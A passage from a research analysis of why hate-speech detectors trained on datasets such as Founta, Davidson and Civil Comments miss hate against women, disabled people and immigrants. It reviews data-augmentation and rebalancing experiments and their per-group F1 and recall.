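| Gay people (sexuality) | under 0.5% | 81% | 74% | 23% | 74% |
| Black people (race) | 5% | 96% | 72% | 33% | 70% |
| Disabled people (disability) | 1% | 23% | 37% | 3% | 71% |
| Muslims (religion) | 1% | 97% | 74% | 2% | 72% |
| Immigrants (nationality) | under 0.5% | 36% | 59% | 2% | 71% |

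"Under 0.5%" stands for cells that Yu and colleagues left blank, presumably because the share rounds to zero.

The Founta data contains little about disabled people or immigrants, and both detectors do badly on these groups, which fits the prediction. But religion is as scarce in that data as disability, and ToxDect-RoBERTa catches 97% of the hate against Muslims. It catches 25% of the hate against women, though gender is the largest named category. In the Davidson tweets, gender and sexuality have equal shares, yet the BERT detector's accuracy is 35% for women and 74% for gay people.

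The rank correlation between a category's share and the detector's result for it is about −0.1 for ToxDect-RoBERTa and −0.4 for each BERT detector, using the results for women to represent gender. The predicted correlation is positive. But with only six categories, a correlation would need to be about 0.9 to be distinguishable from chance, so these figures show only that the expected pattern is not visible.

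HateBERT's results look similar. Its labelled examples came from the OffensEval tweets, where gender's share is 7%, religion's is 1% and no figure is given for disability. On GPT-HateCheck, HateBERT caught 59% of the hate against women, 85% against Muslims and 61% against disabled people.

One earlier result does fit the prediction. The detector that did best on women and immigrants in Multilingual HateCheck was trained partly on Spanish tweets collected for a competition on detecting hate against these two groups. In the English tweets from the same competition, gender has a share of 42% and nationality 11%, which is the highest nationality share in the 15 datasets.

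### Muslims, disabled people and women in the Founta tweets

Errors in the word search could in principle explain the mismatches. The dictionary's precision was about two thirds overall, but Yu and colleagues checked only three posts per category, so the precision for any single category is almost unknown. If two of a category's three posts are correct matches, its true precision could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. The dictionary's recall is also unknown.

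ToxDect-RoBERTa was trained on about 32,000 toxic tweets, so a share of 1% is roughly 320 tweets. For religion, this is unlikely to be a large undercount, because the dictionary includes ordinary words such as "muslim" and "islam". The dictionary also includes words for Christians and Jews, so the number of attacks on Muslims is probably smaller. A few hundred examples were apparently enough for very high recall.

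The count for disability is much less certain. The dictionary lists only insults for this category. If nine tenths of the 320 matches were aimed at people who aren't disabled, only about 30 tweets would attack disabled people. But 76% of the toxic tweets, or about 24,000, contain no word from the dictionary. If 2% of those attacked disabled people without using a listed word, they would add nearly 500. The real number could be anywhere from a tenth of the number for religion to more than that number, so we can't tell from these counts whether the explanation is right about this pair of groups.

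In the other datasets too, a count of insults is a poor measure of how well the data covers hate against a group. Disability's share is 9% across all 15 datasets combined, the same as race and more than twice that of religion (4%), and it reaches 27% in one collection of Reddit posts. Although disabled people are not neglected by this measure, a detector could be trained on thousands of disability slurs from quarrels about politics or video games without any examples of someone calling disabled people a burden.

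A shortage of examples is a poor explanation for the low recall for women. Gender words match about 3,500 of the toxic tweets. Some of these tweets may not attack women, because many of the words are sexist slurs also used as general insults, and the category includes trans people. But even if only a tenth of the matches attacked women, there would be about 350, as many as for all religions together. If the training data is at fault, the problem is more likely to be what the tweets about women contain or how annotators labelled them.

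### Profanity as the main signal

A detector trained on the Founta tweets learns mostly to recognise profanity. Zhou and colleagues found that the toxic label had a correlation of 0.67 with swear words, 0.26 with slurs and other possibly offensive names for minorities, and 0.04 with neutral names such as "gay", "female" and "Muslim". Since 37% of the tweets are toxic, these correlations imply that about 93% of tweets with a swear word are toxic, compared with about 18% of tweets without one and 47% of tweets with a neutral name.

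Only 4.43% of the training tweets contain one of these neutral names, so fewer than 4,000 tweets cover all the minorities on the researchers' list. Some tweets labelled toxic attack nobody. Zhou and colleagues cite a user who complains about being annoying and adds, "I even piss myself off". They suspect the annotators labelled it toxic because of one word.

The detector works well on this kind of material. Zhou and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on the original labels, before they changed any to produce ToxDect-RoBERTa. On test tweets that contain a neutral name for a minority, its F1 was 0.90 and it flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Together with the share of toxic tweets above, these figures imply a recall of about 90%. ToxDect-RoBERTa's recall averaged 56% on GPT-HateCheck. None of Zhou and colleagues' models did well on a separate set of 3,000 handwritten sentences either,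 where the 300 toxic ones contain almost no swear words (for example, "Cheese is made by french people who smell").

This supports the version of the representation explanation in which the training data lacks some kinds of hate. It explains why a detector trained on these tweets would miss calm contempt, but not why it would miss so much more of it when it targets disabled people or women. Not all the sentences about Muslims in GPT-HateCheck are profane, yet ToxDect-RoBERTa caught nearly all of them.

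The names probably explain the difference. The correlation of 0.04 is an average over 26 search patterns, so some names could be strongly linked with toxicity and others not at all. ToxDect-RoBERTa's scores on HateCheck templates averaged 34 points above the median when the sentence named Black people, which suggests that some links are strong. "Women" and "girls" appear in all kinds of harmless tweets, whereas a few hundred tweets about Muslims could create a strong link if most of them were toxic. Testing this would require counts of both harmless and toxic tweets about each group, but Yu and colleagues' shares cover only posts labelled hateful.

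### Hateful and abusive tweets combined

The Founta shares match what ToxDect-RoBERTa learned as toxic better than what the BERT detector learned as hateful. Yu and colleagues report that 20.69% of the posts in their copy of the Founta tweets are hateful. In the copy that Röttger and colleagues used, 4,965 tweets (5.0%) are labelled "hateful" and 27,150 (27.2%) "abusive". Yu and colleagues must therefore have counted abusive tweets as hateful. Their copy also seems to differ from the full file, where the two labels together cover 32% of the tweets, possibly because some tweets had been deleted.

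Zhou and colleagues combined the two labels in the same way for ToxDect-RoBERTa. The BERT detector was trained on the opposite label for most of these tweets, because Röttger and colleagues put the abusive ones in the non-hateful class. If disability makes up 1% of the combined tweets, or about 320, anywhere from none to all of those could be hateful, so disability's share of the tweets this detector learned as hate could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. For gender, the range is 0% to 71%. The mismatch between the gender share and the result for women is therefore evidence about ToxDect-RoBERTa but almost none about the BERT detector.

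Annotators may well have put many sexist insults in the abusive class. Founta and colleagues' definition of hate speech covers insults based on gender, but their definition of abusive language covers any "strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity". A sexist insult with a swear word fits both. Annotators often confused the labels in early trials, so Founta and colleagues merged "offensive" and "aggressive" into "abusive", but some confusion between "abusive" and "hateful" remained. The paper doesn't break down these labels by target, so there is no direct evidence that women were affected more than other groups.

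### How Davidson's annotators labelled sexist tweets

The evidence is more direct for the Davidson tweets. Davidson and colleagues report that annotators tended to call racist and homophobic slurs hateful but "see sexist language as merely offensive". They add that earlier research found the same tendency.

The researchers defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members, which does not exclude women. They also told annotators to consider the context and not to treat an offensive word as proof of hate. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its label. The majority labelled about 5% of the tweets as hateful, but only 1.3% were unanimously labelled that way. About three quarters were labelled offensive, and Davidson and colleagues note that the tweets their classifier correctly recognised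 as offensive often contain sexist language.

Röttger and colleagues followed this distinction when they trained their BERT detector, so they treated 19,190 offensive tweets as non-hateful and had only 1,430 hateful ones. About 23% of the hateful tweets, or roughly 330, contain a word from the gender list. If more than about 5,400 of the non-hateful tweets also contain one, then tweets with gender words are hateful less often than tweets in the dataset as a whole, which makes these words evidence against hate. The paper doesn't report this number, but it could easily be higher than 5,400, since many of the offensive tweets are sexist.

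The 23% also overstates how many hateful tweets attack women. Davidson and colleagues quote a hateful tweet that calls someone a racist and insults them with both a sexist and a homophobic slur. Yu and colleagues' dictionary would match it under gender, although it was more likely labeled hateful because of the homophobic slur. The heatmap can therefore show equal shares for gender and sexuality even if the hateful class contains many attacks on gay people and few on women.

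The labelling convention is thus a good explanation for this detector's result for women, and a better one than a shortage of sexist tweets. The dataset has plenty of sexist tweets, but most are labelled non-hateful, which is wrong for a detector meant to find hate against women. Having the same annotators label more tweets would mainly add sexist examples to the non-hateful class.

The convention alone does not explain the misses, because Davidson and colleagues describe how annotators treated sexist slurs, whereas the HateCheck templates in the table contain the ordinary words "women", "woman" and "female". The detector could have learned that these words are harmless because they appear alongside the slurs. One of the offensive tweets that Davidson and colleagues quote, a line from a rap song, combines two sexist slurs with "woman". But they did not count how often this happens or report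 what share of sexist tweets got each label. The results for trans people also complicate the explanation. The dictionary puts them in the same category as women, but the detector is twice as accurate for them. Annotators may have treated slurs against trans people more like homophobic ones, which a single gender category cannot show.

The same convention cannot explain ToxDect-RoBERTa's low recall for women. Its toxic class includes abusive tweets, so a sexist insult counts as toxic whichever of the two labels it received. The two detectors may miss hate against women for different reasons.

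### Scarce groups in the Davidson tweets

Disability is scarce in both datasets, but only the Founta-trained BERT detector does badly on it. About 43 of the 1,430 hateful Davidson tweets (3%) match the disability list, and about 29 each match the lists for religion and nationality. The Davidson-trained detector still gets 70–72% of the sentences about disabled people, Muslims and immigrants right, about the same as for Black people, who belong to the largest category.

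These scores are weak evidence that 43 or 29 examples are enough to learn from. The detector wrongly flagged nearly four fifths of HateCheck's neutral and positive sentences about groups, so it would catch much of the hate against disabled people even if it had learned nothing specific about them. Davidson and colleagues' own classifier, a logistic regression model, had a similar fault. The harmless tweets it called hateful or offensive tended to mention race, sexuality or other social categories. One of them praised the casting of an openly gay actor.

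Most hateful tweets in this dataset name or insult a group, partly because Davidson and colleagues searched for tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech. Yu and colleagues' dictionary also draws on Hatebase. As a result, only 5% of the hateful Davidson tweets have no recognised target, compared with 76% of the Founta ones. A detector trained on the Davidson tweets could easily learn that naming almost any group is a sign of hate. "Women" would be an exception if the word appears mainly in tweets labelled offensive rather than hateful.

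Davidson and colleagues' error analysis gives some support to the representation explanation. Their classifier missed almost 40% of the hateful tweets. They conclude that it works well on common kinds of hate, particularly racism against Black people and homophobia, but is less reliable on rarer kinds. Their example is a tweet demanding the deportation of Chinese people and the demolition of Chinatown. But they did not report recall for each group, and they note that many missed tweets lack the slurs most strongly associated with hate. The rarity of the target may therefore matter less than the absence of a familiar slur.

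### Comparing counts and scores in Civil Comments

Civil Comments allows a cleaner comparison because annotators, rather than a dictionary, identified the groups in each comment. Borkan and colleagues report how many comments mention each of five groups and what percentage of those are toxic. They don't report recall, but they report the average equality gap for a later version of Perspective, measured on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic. The gap is positive if toxic sentences with a group's name tend to score higher than other toxic sentences.

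| Group | Comments mentioning it | Toxic share | Toxic comments | Average equality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women ("female") | 53,429 | 13.7% | 7,300 | −0.06 |
| Men ("male") | 44,484 | 15.0% | 6,700 | −0.12 |
| Gay people ("homosexual") | 10,997 | 28.4% | 3,100 | +0.29 |
| Trans people ("transgender") | 2,499 | 21.3% | 530 | +0.09 |
| Straight people ("heterosexual") | 1,291 | 22.8% | 290 | +0.02 |

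Toxic sentences score lowest for the two groups with the most examples. There are nearly 14 times as many toxic comments about women as about trans people, but toxic sentences with "transgender" score higher than those with "female". The gap has a rank correlation of −0.5 with the number of toxic comments and +0.8 with the share of comments that are toxic. We would expect this pattern if a detector learns how often comments naming a group are toxic, and the opposite if it just needed more examples.

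With five groups, neither correlation is statistically significant. Perspective's training data is also private and much larger than Civil Comments, so the toxic shares only indicate how people talk about these groups in online comments. Jigsaw had already added harmless examples to this version to weaken the link between some names and toxicity. The groups were in the same order before that change, with gaps in the original version of +0.33 for "homosexual", +0.12 for "transgender", +0.10 for "heterosexual", +0.03 for "female" and +0.02 for "male".

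The comparison gives little evidence about hate against trans people when the wording varies, and Borkan and colleagues' table of comment counts has no row for disabled people or immigrants. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has labels for all three groups. Someone could train a detector on it, measure recall for each group at a fixed threshold, and compare the results with the number of hateful posts about each group and the share of mentions of that group that are hateful.

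## Experiments that add or rebalance training examples

The direct test of the representation explanation is to train the same model repeatedly, changing only the training posts about one group, and measure recall on the same test posts at the same threshold. Comparing existing detectors can't isolate the effect of training data, because their datasets differ in more than the groups they cover. The test also needs a control that adds the same number of posts about other groups, because almost any extra data improves a poorly trained detector. If scarcity explains the gap, adding posts about disabled people should raise recall on hate against them more than adding posts about other groups does.

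None of the experiments below does all of this, and most report F1 instead of recall. They show that extra data often improves detection of hate against groups with few training examples, though much of the benefit comes from data that has little to do with those groups.

### Adding 30,000 synthetic posts

Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, trained DeBERTa, a model related to BERT, on 1,000 random posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They then retrained it with up to 30,000 synthetic posts added, half of them hateful. The corpus labels seven categories of target. Race and gender are the most common, while age, disability and religion are much rarer.

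Casula and Tonelli generated the synthetic posts with four open language models: OPT, T5, and their instruction-tuned versions, OPT-IML and Flan-T5. They kept a post only if a detector trained on the original 1,000 posts gave it the intended label. This filter removes mislabelled posts, but it also removes hateful posts that the original detector misses, which are the most useful ones for improving it.

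They also tried two simpler methods. One repeats the 1,000 posts until there are 31,000. The other, Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), makes altered copies by replacing words with synonyms and inserting, swapping or deleting words. The table shows F1 on hateful posts, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results for the best setup overall, which combines altered copies with posts generated with T5.

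| Target category | 1,000 posts | Repeated posts | Altered copies | Altered copies and T5 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.695 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.596 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.815 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.628 |
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.808 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.588 |

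In the best setup, F1 rose by 14.3 points for religion, 11.0 for disability and 9.9 for origin, compared with six to eight points for gender, race and sexuality. These gains seem to support the representation explanation only in part. Age, the rarest category, gained just 4.3 points, and disability had a higher F1 than gender before Casula and Tonelli added any examples, although the corpus contains far more posts about gender.

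Most of the gains came without new information about any group. Repeating the same posts produced 7.1 of the 9.9 points gained for origin and 8.6 of the 14.3 for religion. The original detector probably trained too briefly, since the models with 31,000 examples received more than 18 times as many updates. For disability, altered copies alone produced 10.1 of the 11.0 points, although they contain no new stereotypes and keep the original mix of groups.

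T5 generated posts from a few examples, with no target group specified, and two annotators judged none of the sampled posts realistic. Adding the generated posts to the training data still raised F1 for disability from 0.698 to 0.774, though the detector can't have learned much about contempt for disabled people from them.

### More data or better balance

Half of the setups gave the language model a target category for each post and asked for equal numbers in all seven. The other half left the category open. Comparing the two halves separates the effect of better balance from that of more data, but only roughly, since the filter left different numbers of posts in different setups.

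When the detector trained on generated posts without altered copies, naming the category raised F1 by an average of about three points for religion and disability, one for sexuality and less than one for gender, but lowered it by about one point for age. These averages exclude one of the eight pairs of setups because most of its published scores repeat another setup's, apparently by mistake. When half of the synthetic posts were altered copies, the benefit disappeared, and the average change across all eight pairs was −0.2 points for disability, +0.1 for religion, −0.6 for origin and −1.3 for age.

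Better balance therefore added little, but the test was weak because the language models often produced posts that didn't match the requested category. Annotators found that only 36–66% of the posts matched, depending on the setup. One post that was supposed to be about age insulted white men instead.

Casula and Tonelli also tested the detectors on HateCheck, where balance seemed to matter more. The table gives F1 on hateful sentences. The last two columns show results from combining altered copies with posts generated by a fine-tuned OPT model.

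| Target group | 1,000 posts | Altered copies | OPT, category left open | OPT, equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.142 | 0.400 | 0.354 | 0.458 |
| Trans people | 0.101 | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.526 |
| Gay people | 0.252 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.646 |
| Black people | 0.216 | 0.643 | 0.581 | 0.671 |
| Disabled people | 0.113 | 0.463 | 0.372 | 0.533 |
| Muslims | 0.147 | 0.546 | 0.538 | 0.608 |
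| Immigrants | 0.109 | 0.420 | 0.402 | 0.529 |

Recall for disabled people must have risen sharply. HateCheck has more hateful than harmless sentences about every group, so an F1 of 0.113 requires recall below about 12%. An F1 of 0.533 requires recall of at least 36%, even with no false alarms.

Making the categories equal in size helped disabled people in this setup, but it also helped nearly every other group. Across the four pairs that used OPT or OPT-IML, F1 rose by an average of 12 points for disabled people and 10 for Black people, although race was already one of the largest categories. With T5 and Flan-T5, equal category sizes lowered F1 by about three points for both groups. If better balance had caused the gains, they should have favoured the scarce groups more clearly.

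The gap between the highest and lowest group F1 scores grew from 15 points with the original posts to 21 in the best setup. Women had the lowest score in that setup, although gender is one of the two best-covered categories in the corpus.

### Equal numbers for 34 groups

Zhang and colleagues came closer to controlling the number of examples for each group. To build *PersonaHate*, they had eight language models write short monologues in the voices of invented characters and six AI judges label them. The training set has up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts about each of 34 groups, roughly 67,000 in all.

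They chose 12 groups on which Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small general language model, had low F1 without training. For each group, they fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 texts about that group alone, then compared it with a model fine-tuned on the whole set. The table gives F1 on HateBench for nine of the 12 groups.

| Target group | No training | Own group only | All 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
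| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Physically disabled people | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| Cognitively disabled people | 17.6 | 42.7 | 77.6 |
| Muslims | 37.9 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Black people | 39.3 | 63.4 | 79.6 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Christians | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |

Across all 12 groups, average F1 rose from 28.1% to 55.6% with texts about that group alone, and to 79.9% with the full set. The full set has about as many texts about each group as that group's own set, so the second increase, 24 points on average, must come almost entirely from texts about other groups.

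The first increase is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune the model on 2,000 texts about a different group for comparison. The model may have improved partly by learning the task itself. Before fine-tuning, it was close to useless on every test set, with an average F1 of 9.1% across four of them. Even after training on one group, it was not a good detector. About 42% of HateBench texts are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 59%.

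F1 still ranged from 67.1% for Asian people to 87.9% for immigrants, even though every group had almost the same number of training texts. Some of this spread may come from false alarms, which were the main problem when GPT-5-mini labelled the same texts. The judges' own gaps in detecting hate may also have carried over into the training labels, because two of the six judges were Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

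A smaller experiment in the same paper better supports the representation explanation. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 examples about six recent topics, including hate based on age, and used them to fine-tune Cardiff-RoBERTa, which had already been trained on 13 hate-speech datasets. The model's F1 for age rose from 42.5% to 61.5%, while its F1 for anti-Asian hate, which it already detected fairly well, rose only from 76.7% to 79.5%. The gap between the best and worst topics fell from 36 points to 18.

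These scores must be averages over hateful and harmless posts, because in the same table Gemini 2.5 Flash has an F1 of 34.7% for age but a recall of 3%. Part of the improvement may also come from learning the test's definition of hate. Some of the topics, such as masks and vaccines, fall outside most lists of protected characteristics, so a detector could have labeled posts about them harmless.

Zhang and colleagues also increased the number of groups in the training set from 10 to 17 to 34. Average F1 over four test sets rose from 74.3% to 75.6% and then to 77.6%. The number of texts also rose, from 20,000 to 67,000, so the added groups may not explain the whole gain. The paper doesn't break these scores down by group. At a fixed size of 10,000 texts from one language model, training on 34 groups instead of five raised average F1 from 72.4% to 74.7% according to the paper's table, or from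 69.1% to 75.8% according to its text.

### Groups missing from the training data

Yoder and colleagues tested the extreme case of scarcity, in which a group has no training examples. They trained a separate DistilBERT model, a compact version of BERT, on hate against each of ten groups and tested it on the other nine. They combined posts from four datasets and made 30% of the posts about each group hateful, so that differences in how common hate is would not distort the F1 scores. The table shows half of the groups.

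| Trained on hate against | Women | LGBTQ+ people | Black people | Muslims and Arabs | Jews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.1 | 57.3 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 29.1 | 72.4 | 22.2 | 15.2 | 20.3 |
| Black people | 28.6 | 23.9 | 78.2 | 28.4 | 32.7 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 30.1 | 28.0 | 38.6 | 77.0 | 57.3 |
| Jews | 14.3 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 25.5 | 79.9 |

Across all ten groups, average F1 was 69% when the training and test groups matched and 32% when they didn't. Yoder and colleagues don't report recall, but the F1 scores limit what it could have been. The detector trained on hate against women must have caught at least 54% of the hate against women, and the one trained on hate against Jews at most 26% of it.

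Hate against women was the hardest to detect without training on examples of it. Detectors trained on hate against other groups averaged an F1 of 26% on it, the lowest for any group. The detector trained on hate against women averaged 46% on the other groups, the highest of the ten detectors. That detector also had the most training data.

A detector trained mainly on racist posts is likely to miss misogyny. When Yoder and colleagues merged the groups into broader categories, a detector trained on hate about race or ethnicity had an F1 of 73.7% on religious hate but only 41.8% on hate about gender and sexuality. This could help explain why detectors catch hate against Muslims even when few of their training posts concern religion. But a post attacking Muslims and Arabs can count as both racial and religious, so the higher score on religious hate may come partly from near-identical posts in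 both categories. A detector trained only on hate against Black people had an F1 of just 28.4% on hate against Muslims and Arabs.

Training-set size explains only part of how well each detector did on its own group. The rank correlation between size and F1 was about 0.5, which is not significant with ten groups. The detector for white people had 2,328 training posts and an F1 of 70.6%, about the same as the one for women, which had 27,960 posts. The detectors for men and Christians had the least training data, about 1,800 posts each, and the lowest F1 scores, 47.2% and 52.1%. Yoder and colleagues doubt that size had much effect on how well detectors transferred to other groups, because detectors with little data still did well on groups of the same kind.

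Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller loss in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*. They trained each detector on HateXplain posts about one category (race, religion or sexual orientation) and scored it with macro F1 over three labels (normal, offensive and hateful). The average was 0.483 on the category used for training and 0.450 on the others. The detector trained on race scored higher on religion (0.52) than the detector trained on religion (0.47), which they attribute to the larger number of posts about race.

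The two studies' results may differ because they used different kinds of harmless posts. In HateXplain, harmless posts also have target labels, so the hateful and harmless posts in each category were about the same kind of group. Yoder and colleagues also used harmless posts that mention no group. A detector trained on those can learn to treat the word "Jews" itself as a sign of hate, which doesn't help with posts about women. Differences are also harder to see in Ludwig and colleagues' results because all their detectors were weak.

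Ludwig and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They nearly tripled the data by translating posts into another language and back, and they balanced the three labels during training. These steps raised macro F1 to 0.513 on the training category and 0.475 on the others, but the gap grew slightly, from 3.3 points to 3.8. Adding unlabelled posts about the missing category worked better. The most successful method, in which the detector gradually labels those posts itself, raised the scores to 0.525 and 0.498 and narrowed the gap to 2.7 points.

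Neither study could test most of the groups with low recall. Yoder and colleagues required at least 900 hateful posts per group, so they left out disabled people and immigrants and merged trans people into a broader LGBTQ+ group. Ludwig and colleagues dropped gender and origin because each had fewer than 60 usable hateful posts. Recall can vary between groups even when a detector is trained on data written specifically about minorities. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) describes a Portuguese detector of this kind whose recall on social media posts averaged 0.64 across groups but was 0.80 for religious groups.

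### Training on HateCheck

In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tried Röttger and colleagues' suggestion of adding HateCheck cases to the training data. They trained BERT on the Davidson or Founta tweets as before, then on HateCheck sentences about six of the seven groups, and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each group.

Accuracy on the group left out rose significantly with either set of tweets. A detector can therefore learn from "Muslims are disgusting" that "disabled people are disgusting" is hateful, without any new examples about disabled people. For simple attacks, hateful sentences that name a variety of groups seem to substitute well for examples about the scarce group.

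But the sentences about the seventh group use the same templates as the training sentences, so this was an easy form of transfer. When Luz de Araujo and Roth left out a whole class of tests, such as those involving negation, accuracy did not improve significantly. Accuracy can also rise just because a detector flags more. Since 69% of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, a detector that flagged all of them would be 69% accurate, which is higher than the Founta-trained detector's accuracy for women, disabled people or immigrants.

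The extra training also made the detectors significantly worse on ordinary tweets. Before it, macro F1 was 69.7% on the Davidson tweets and 71.7% on the Founta tweets. Some of the new errors came from patterns peculiar to HateCheck, where every sentence with spaces between its letters is hateful. After training on such sentences, one detector labelled a scholarship request written this way as hate speech with near certainty, though it had previously given the correct label a probability of 98%. The training did help a detector recognise a hateful tweet about men, a group HateCheck doesn't cover.

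### Adding only harmless sentences

Adding only harmless posts can show whether a detector relies on the link between a group's name and hate. Dixon and colleagues ran such an experiment, though their aim was to reduce false alarms. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to their training comments. The passages contained the identity terms most strongly linked with toxicity. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the share of toxic examples among those containing it down to the average for comments of similar length. As a control, they trained another detector with 4,620 random passages instead, and they trained every version ten times.

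They measured unevenness by summing the differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate. The sum for false alarms is larger than the number of terms, so it must cover all ten runs. Dividing the sums by 51 terms and ten runs gives the average difference, which fell from about 14.5 percentage points to 10.4 for false alarms and from 7.2 to 6.0 for misses. The random passages reduced neither average. AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

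Misses therefore became slightly more even across terms, but Dixon and colleagues don't report whether overall recall rose or fell. If recall for toxic comments about gay people started unusually high and then fell, the differences would shrink without any gain for other groups. The researchers also chose a new threshold for each detector, which could hide a general drop in scores.

Results from Perspective suggest that adding harmless examples can leave a recall gap in place. After Jigsaw added them, toxic sentences with "homosexual" or "female" scored lower relative to the rest than before, but the difference between the two words' average equality gaps grew from 0.30 to 0.35. Harmless examples can reduce false alarms, but they don't include the kinds of hate that a detector misses.

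### Varying the number of examples

No experiment described here varies the number of posts about disabled people, trans people or immigrants in several steps and reports recall at each step. The experiment by Alloula and colleagues has the right design, but it covers none of these three groups separately and reports balanced accuracy rather than recall. Published results rarely give false alarms for each group, so readers cannot work out how many extra false alarms would come with each added point of recall.

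A suitable experiment would start with a training set containing no posts about disabled people, then replace 100, 200, 400 and 800 posts about other groups with posts about disabled people. The total size, labelling rules and share of hateful posts would stay the same. With 400 hateful test posts about disabled people, a measured recall of 60% would be accurate to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise as large as the one Casula and Tonelli found in F1. Repeating the experiment with only insults, and then with only condescending posts, would show whether the training set lacks examples in general or examples of a particular type. Researchers could also fit Rolf and colleagues' formula to the results to estimate how much of the gap would remain with unlimited data.
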